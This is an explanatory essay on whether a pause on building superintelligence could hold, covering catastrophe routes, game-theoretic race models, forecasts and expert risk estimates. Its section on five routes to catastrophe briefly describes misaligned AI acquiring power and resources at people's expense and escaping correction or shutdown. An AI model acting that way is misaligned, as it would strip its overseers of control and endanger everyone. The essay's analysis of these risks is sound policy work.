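# Can catastrophe from advanced AI be avoided, and what would have to hold

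## What has to be prevented, and who would have to hold back

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, but companies in the United States and China are trying to. Supporters expect breakthroughs in science, medicine and economic productivity, but many researchers fear a catastrophe that no country would escape. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that most critics of this proposal attack its feasibility rather than its aim. These critics argue that if one country stops and its rival does not, the rival wins. The problem is therefore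 whether laws, threats or agreements can hold back companies and states that each follow their own interest.

Much of the literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than superintelligence, where AGI means AI that matches the most competent humans across cognitive work. Once AI systems can do AI research, they can help produce more capable successors, which then do the research better still. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that because of this recursive self-improvement, superintelligence may follow soon after AGI.

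### Five routes to catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people (about one in eighty people alive today) or do harm of comparable moral weight. They describe five ways such a catastrophe could happen.

One catastrophe to prevent is takeover by misaligned AI. An AI system is aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend. Developers might, by default, create AGI with goals they did not intend, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. A capable enough system could learn to acquire both at people's expense. Takeover is the extreme case of loss of control, which means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them any longer.

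Misuse, by contrast, is a risk if people do keep control of AI. Whoever commands an advanced system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, and use it to seize power over the world. A preventive war can start merely because a government believes a rival is about to gain this advantage, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it. Nuclear weapons make this more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could help a state locate an enemy's submarines and missiles, and how autonomous weapons could quickly disable command systems. A state that doubts its ability to retaliate has reason to keep its forces ready to launch at a moment's notice.

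The remaining routes involve no single decisive event. Rapid advances may set off a series of disruptions, each leaving societies less able to cope with the next, until they break down and do not recover. Power may instead pass to AI gradually, as competition pushes firms and governments to hand over more and more decisions, until people no longer control the overall outcome even though each system follows its instructions faithfully.

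A regime could do what its designers promised and still leave some of these routes to catastrophe open. Technical success in aligning AI would remove only the takeover route, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, and even that success might not carry over to later, more powerful systems. A halt before superintelligence would directly address takeover, misuse and the motive for preventive war, but accumulating disruption and the gradual transfer of power could both continue with AI well short of superintelligence.

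### Why restraint is a problem of coordination

In a race, a company or state develops AI as fast as possible to beat a rival, giving up some safety to do so. A pause, or moratorium, halts development towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely.

The first developer to build advanced AI gets the gain from speed, but everybody would suffer if control were lost. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat loss of control as a public harm that threatens the developer as well as its rivals. Unlike a factory owner who lives upstream of their own pollution, a developer who took the danger seriously would have a selfish reason to stop. But stopping alone may buy little safety, because much of the danger remains if a rival carries on, and the developer that stopped has also given up its chance of winning.

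Companies already feel this pressure. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do so. He also notes that companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months in 2023, whereas by 2025 external testing typically lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage concedes that better-organized testing explains some of the change, but doubts that it explains all of it, because models still reached the public with faults that the companies knew of or could easily have found.

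The groups that could prevent harm also differ from the groups that would suffer it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable.

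Two terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, help describe this kind of problem. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched would be alone. A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player best whatever the other player does.

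Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to express the view of those who favour racing. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both paused.

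The game changes if a side that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, because even the winner has to live with a hastily built system that it may not control. Each side now does better to pause if its rival pauses, but still does better to race if its rival races. The game therefore has two equilibria, a joint pause and a joint race. Game theorists call it a trust game, or stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance through penalties, because each side gains by cheating even if the other keeps its word. In a trust game, each side mainly needs assurance that the other is pausing. Which game the rivals are playing depends on how they weigh losing control against losing the race, and researchers use formal race models to try to work out where one game becomes the other.

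### Who could build it

For now, only a few parties would have to hold back. In December 2026, three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. On some measures the gap is narrow. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 53 each, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Such comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model for a time, a decision that forecasters discuss in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

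Hardware is a large part of why the list is short. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Roussel and colleagues model the race as a contest between just two states, citing the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent.

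Still, the list of those who would have to hold back could grow. Moonshot promised to publish its model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which would let anyone with enough hardware run the model. Others could steal weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level withstands the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. They also expect better algorithms and chips to make very large data centres less necessary over time. An arrangement that binds only today's leaders may therefore not work for long.

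Even if China could race to superintelligence, Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, do not think it yet appears bent on doing so. Sceptics of a moratorium point out that shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over 53 billion dollars of investment.

### How soon it could arrive

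In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

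Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR, which judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

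Much depends on that one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true pace between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved in both directions within the year. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the dates had slipped, and the risk specialist Malcolm Murray attributed the wider trend to uneven AI performance. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measured progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The project's summer update reported only slightly shorter timelines, and the jump followed in November.

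Others expect slower progress. Before the November update, an author at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%. That does not strictly contradict a forecast for later that year, but the outlook is very different. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same 2025 volume as Brundage, assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

Forecasts of slow AI progress have a poor recent record, at least in mathematics. In an autumn 2023 survey, AI researchers thought it would take 22 years before AI could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. By October 2026 OpenAI was releasing a collection of mathematical manuscripts, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses. It is safer to plan a regime on the assumption that time is short. If progress is fast, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate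 will arrive too late, which would be worse than having a regime ready earlier than needed.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is also the largest source on the danger itself. It covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Separate random groups of them answered differently worded questions. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The wording evidently changed the answers by as much as the risk the researchers wanted to measure.

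Even allowing for such doubts, the survey found widespread concern. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and no majority favored slowing down. About 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, while 38% said faster progress would. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who did had no special skill in forecasting.

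In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. The two estimates assume different levels of technology, so they don't show how much a given pause would reduce the risk, but they suggest that experts see more danger in reaching the higher level quickly.

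Higher estimates often reflect a lower threshold for catastrophe. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. With pragmatic safeguards, they still put the chance above 10% in five of those areas.

Individual estimates range across almost the whole scale. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts extinction at about 50% with no date attached. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, one of the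 founders of modern machine learning, who considers it effectively zero. The same paper found that many AI experts know little of the core concepts of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, over half of the researchers thought that concerns about future AI rest largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research.

### The case that the danger is overstated

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives the fullest account of a serious objection to the claim that recursive self-improvement will quickly make AI many times more intelligent than people. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad replies that a claim of such extreme growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth does not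 provide it. A famous model from 1960, for example, extended the population trend of its day and projected an infinite number of people on Earth by 2026.

Research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved; by the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but only by adding labour and capital as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.

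This is a good argument against confidence in an explosion, and the recent acceleration at Anthropic does not refute it, since fast growth can still level off. It is a weaker argument against restraint. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, which may be enough for large-scale misuse, accumulating disruption or a gradual transfer of power. Governments would still need to respond to these risks, though slower growth would give them more time.

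Rendall and colleagues report a different doubt from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even against superintelligence. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that nothing gets through. Fearon thinks it would struggle to overcome the countermeasures, and even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change a military balance. If he is right, a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power is much harder to obtain, so states have less to gain from racing and less to fear from a rival who gets ahead. But Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis. Nuclear arsenals also work by threatening other governments, so they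 offer no obvious protection against an AI system that has escaped control.

### What a proposed regime has to show

The designers of any regime first have to establish whether rivals gain more by racing or by pausing, because a pause that both sides want needs far less policing than one that both want to break. They then have to show that the regime is better than the alternatives. One alternative is to build superintelligence first and rely on the lead for protection. Another is deterrence. In its best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state close to superintelligence expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

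An agreement must also specify what it limits and when the limits end. A common candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The limits mean little without verification, which is how the parties check that the others comply. Verification has to work fast enough to prevent breakout, in which a cheat finishes a forbidden project before the others can detect and stop it. Even a cheat who expects to be caught may go ahead if the prize outweighs the penalty, so the penalties have to be assessed separately. Earlier attempts to restrain dangerous technologies give some idea of how often states have managed all this. Finally, governments must be able to hold the companies on their own soil to the limits, and the United States, China and enough other states must be willing to join.

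## Working out whether rivals gain more by racing or by pausing

Whether a self-interested state would keep to a pause depends on how far ahead it is, how much it would gain by winning, how likely rushing is to cause a catastrophe, and how bad it thinks that catastrophe would be. Several researchers have built mathematical models that use these quantities to work out whether such a state would race or pause. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the models cannot predict what the United States or China will do. They are more useful for finding out which quantities matter most, and how bad a catastrophe has to look before a state expects to gain more by pausing.

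### Why competitors give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, and later models build on it. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a system that works as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

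A team scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team reduces safety until the higher chance of winning no longer outweighs the greater risk of disaster if it wins.

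The table below applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2, so differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. The percentages are the chance of disaster in equilibrium.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
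| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams raises the danger because losing to a rival is worse. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one.

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster, because a team that does not know how capable it is cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Once every team knows the others' capabilities, the level of safety the leader chooses depends on its lead over the runner-up. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which gives it a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

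That result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow luck to affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. In a highly decisive race, rivals cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close, much as before. In a less decisive race, rushing does little to improve a state's chance of winning, and openness helps because a state that sees it is far behind has less reason to take risks. In their main simulation, openness became safer than secrecy once decisiveness fell below 6, on a scale where 0 is a pure lottery and a small lead already matters a great deal at 10.

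The early missile race shows the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles fast to catch up. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible evidence of Soviet capability might have prevented the race. Sputnik's public launch, by contrast, sped up competition by showing that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

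They also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, a bomb looked achievable, and the US government was spending heavily to speed up the work. Nobody can measure how decisive these races were, so the cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. But if AI follows the same course, the temptation to cut corners will grow as the route to superintelligence becomes clearer, which is a reason to settle the terms of a pause early.

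### How bad a catastrophe must look

In both of these models, a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Human extinction plausibly is. Roussel and colleagues therefore let a catastrophe cost more than defeat, and they replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Two states make that choice once, and five quantities decide what each gets:

- Δ, the capability gap, is the leader's head start. It is 0 if the rivals are level.
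- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C, the cost of lost control, sets the payoff from a catastrophe, which is −C for both states.
- σ, the uncertainty, governs how far luck decides the race.
- s, the safety level, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

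If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so level rivals each have a 50% chance. A state that races while its rival pauses gains an advantage equal to the safety it gives up, 1 − s = 0.15. Roussel and colleagues divide this advantage by σ, because it matters more when luck matters less, to get the boost B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing while the other pauses raises a level rival's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

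A state thinking of breaking a joint pause has to compare these prospects: a smaller chance of a safe win, or a larger chance of a win with a 15% risk of ruin. Setting the two expected payoffs equal gives the point at which it switches. If its rival is pausing, a state does better to pause when

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If its rival is racing, the state does better to pause only when

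C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Both thresholds rise with W, because a bigger prize is worth more risk, and with q, because a state that expects to lose has more to gain by overtaking. For the values below, the threshold is much higher against a racing rival than against a pausing one, because pausing alone adds little safety.

### Level rivals

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part. For evenly matched rivals, q is 0.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The next table gives one state's payoffs at three values of C, one below both thresholds, one between them, and one above both.

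| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races alone** | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| **It pauses alone** | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 4, they are in a trust game, because each does worse by racing alone than by pausing jointly. At C = 10, each state pauses whatever the other does, so neither needs assurance that the other will pause.

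Since a total defeat is worth 0 here and a victory 1, a C of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A leader who regards extinction as far worse than defeat will easily meet that condition. A leader who regards subjection to a hostile power as almost as bad as extinction has a C close to zero and will race, even while accepting the 15% risk. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the technology but disagree about whether to pause.

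### When one side is ahead

When one state leads, the two states become willing to pause at different values of C. With a gap of Δ = 0.2, a third more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing against a pausing rival, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader always does better to pause if the laggard pauses, and once C reaches about 1.4, it pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard will not join a pause until C reaches about 3.6.

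Both rivals race below the lower threshold, and both pause above the upper one. Between them, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still has a 62% chance of winning safely, and the added danger of speeding up would outweigh the gain.

Reassurance alone cannot fix this, because the laggard already knows that the leader is pausing and races for exactly that reason. Once the gap exceeds about 0.13, the states are no longer in a trust game with two equilibria to choose between. The laggard needs a better offer. *The IAEA Solution*, an analysis of technology races, describes one possible offer, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, sharing the benefits of superintelligence itself would lower W.

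The table below shows how much a smaller W or a larger σ would help.

| | Level rivals: pause if the other pauses | Level rivals: pause even if the other races | Gap of 0.2: leader pauses, laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | C ≥ 1.59 | C ≥ 8.86 | C from 1.35 to 3.56 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | C ≥ 0.76 | C ≥ 2.16 | C from 0.70 to 1.57 |
| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | C ≥ 0.81 | C ≥ 5.91 | C from 0.65 to 2.19 |

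If σ doubles, racing becomes less attractive because it raises a level rival's chance of winning to only 68%. Leaving the loser with 0.3 instead of nothing has a similar effect on the condition for a joint pause. Whether winning brings dominance, and so whether W is near 1, belongs to the discussion of the case for building superintelligence first.

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. Doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence would need a separate term. Their σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10, and σ = 0.2 to 5.

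In this model, even a hopeless laggard stays tempted to race until C reaches about 4.2, because racing costs it nothing and its recklessness does no harm unless it wins. A real government would have to pay for the data centres, so it might be less tempted. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another analysis of risky technology races, finds that a laggard with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A laggard is more worrying when it is close enough to have a serious chance of winning, as the leading Chinese developers appear to be today. But nobody has worked out how to convert a lead in months into a value of Δ, so it is unclear whether the United States and China are nearer to the trust game or to the case where only the leader pauses.

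### What a joint pause is worth

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause only changes how carefully the states proceed. One of them still wins, and at W = 1 a state level with its rival has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. Many supporters of a moratorium instead mean that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe, and that nobody dominates anyone in the meantime. The states can face a different game depending on which kind of pause is meant.

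Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of those who want to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing dangerous for the state that races, because racing invites a preventive attack and losing control of superintelligence would be as dangerous as an enemy having it. Whoever controls it at home could also escape democratic checks. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

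For a state that cares only about survival, this reasoning does lead to a trust game. Suppose the state gets 1 if it stays secure and 0 if it is destroyed or dominated by a rival. A joint pause that leaves everyone secure is worth 1. Racing alone is worth less if it carries any risk of war or loss of control, so the state has no reason to break a pause that it trusts. But a state that wants supremacy for its own sake would gain something from victory that the pause does not give it. The argument therefore depends on the rivals' aims being defensive enough, which Katzke and Futerman assume rather than show.

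A 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out the case of a state that does want to win. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A state that builds alone either wins or loses control. It does better to join the pause once the probability of losing control exceeds

gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of it is enough to deter a state from racing, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that a rival could build superintelligence in secret and win outright, so only a risk well above 50% would deter anyone. A threshold that high would be right only if catastrophe were no worse than winning is good. The formula leaves out the fear of losing, however strong, because a state cannot lose to a rival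 that has paused. But that fear matters if the state doubts that the rival has paused.

These ratios are higher than the 1.6 of Roussel and colleagues partly because they use a different baseline. At a 15% risk, the post's formula requires catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, with both measured against a world in which nobody builds. If the baseline is defeat instead, that becomes a C of 2.3. The formula of Roussel and colleagues also gives 2.3 for evenly matched rivals when luck plays no part, so the two calculations agree much better than their headline figures suggest.

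Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, reach a similar dividing line by another route. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

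(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is its extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, this gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If c is above 2.4, the countries are in a trust game.

In this model, one country never holds back while the other accelerates. Both suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, even if the cautious country wins the race, so caution does nothing to reduce the harm once the rival has sped up. That assumption is reasonable if the main danger is a war set off by the race. If the danger comes mainly from the winner's own system, it makes more sense to count only the winner's safety, as Roussel and colleagues do, and a leader may then gain by staying cautious alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later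 RAND paper (Root, 2026), also finds that adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### How sure each side must be

Rivals in a trust game still need assurance that the other is pausing, and how much they need varies a great deal.

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because a joint pause is so much better than a joint race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 from a joint pause and 1 from a joint race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that pauses alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by pausing if it thinks the other has more than an 11% chance of pausing.

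Another of their examples instead favors racing. In this example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. A state that wants to survive will then build. Holding back would be safer only if the United States were more than 90% confident that China would hold back too.

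In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the confidence that level rivals need in each other varies even within a single trust game. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state needs to be 79% sure that its rival is pausing if C is 2, 31% sure if C is 4, and only 3% sure if C is 8. Weak verification would therefore be enough for governments that are very afraid of a catastrophe. Governments that are only somewhat afraid would need strong verification, even though they too would prefer a joint pause. The post's claim that a treaty in a trust game strictly needs no enforcement holds only once the parties are that confident.

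### What the models leave out

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a pause removes all risk. Suppose a 5% chance of catastrophe remains after a pause, while racing still brings the same boost and the same 15% risk. For level rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the value of C needed for a joint pause rises from 1.6 to 2.7, and the value needed to pause against a racing rival rises from 8.9 to almost 14. Some risk probably would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report the argument that alignment research depends on having more capable systems to study. If so, a pause would also slow the work meant to make superintelligence safe. A proposed pause therefore has to include a plan for reducing the danger while it lasts.

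The 15% risk from racing is also weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues base it on the 2023 survey of AI researchers and an older one that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Neither survey measures how much risk racing adds compared with pausing. If the true figure were 5%, the thresholds for level rivals would be 2.9 and 5.2. The gap between them narrows because s sets both the safety a race gives up and the speed it gains, so a race that gives up less safety also gains less speed. In reality, a state might gain a lot of speed for a little extra danger, or the reverse.

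Counting only the winner's safety leaves out the danger from the loser. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states invest less in safety when the loser's precautions also matter, as they would if both sides ran risky tests. This is because each state bears the whole burden of its own caution, while part of the benefit depends on its rival. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence after the race is won, and might lose control of it.

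They also expect that more players would shrink the range in which a pause makes sense, because extra teams usually raise the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A two-state model will therefore look less reasonable if the number of serious competitors grows.

Real governments have more options than a single choice between racing and pausing. They could slow down without stopping, which Roussel and colleagues expect would sometimes be the best choice. They could also sabotage a rival's project, or respond to what the rival did earlier, which can make cooperation easier to sustain. A pause may look more attractive early, while there is much to learn about safety, than later, when more caution adds little safety and a rival may be about to break out.

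### When leaders disagree about the danger

In all these models, both sides agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. If they disagree, a joint pause becomes considerably harder. Suppose the rivals are again level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, but one government thinks C is 4 and the other thinks it is 1. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one would have joined a pause, but it would pause alone only if it put C at 8.9 or more, so it races too.

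Misjudging a rival can do the same damage. If both governments privately think C is 4, but each believes the other thinks it is 1, both will race. Seeing the rival pause would help correct the mistake, but someone has to pause first. A newsletter essay, *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, warns that what one side regards as reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. It adds that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians may see the uncertainties differently even within the same government. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. This is a strong condition, because each side must know the danger, know that the other knows it, and so on.

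When one side leads, the government that is behind has to see more danger than the leader does before it will pause. With a gap of 0.2, a leader that thinks C is 2 already pauses, and raising its estimate would not change its choice. The laggard pauses only if it thinks C is at least 3.6. Scientific exchanges meant to build a shared view of the danger would therefore do the most good with the laggard.

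Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when safety is a matter of degree. If one state is less concerned about a disaster, it takes fewer precautions, and a more careful rival then takes fewer too. They suggest that autocracies may be the less careful states because democracies tend to do more to avoid casualties in war, though this falls well short of evidence about AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but its author doubts that an outsider can tell how much this means.

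Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted over 30,000 signatures, polls showing public concern, and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since. This is good evidence of growing worry, but C measures the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning, so it may not rise if a government comes to care more about both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win.

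### When politicians and companies choose

The C that matters is that of the people who decide for a state, and what is good for them may be bad for their country. Roussel and colleagues give the example of a US president, who faces an election every four years and so has reason to favour quick results. If C were 3 for the country as a whole, evenly matched rivals would be in a trust game. But a president who gave only half weight to a catastrophe likely to happen after they left office would act as if C were 1.5, which is just low enough to make racing the better choice.

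Concentrated power could distort the choice more seriously. Katzke and Futerman rightly count the domestic power that superintelligence would give its controllers as a harm to a democratic state. But for the officials or executives who expect to be in control, that power could be part of what they hope to gain. They could then favor racing even when it seemed likely to leave the country worse off.

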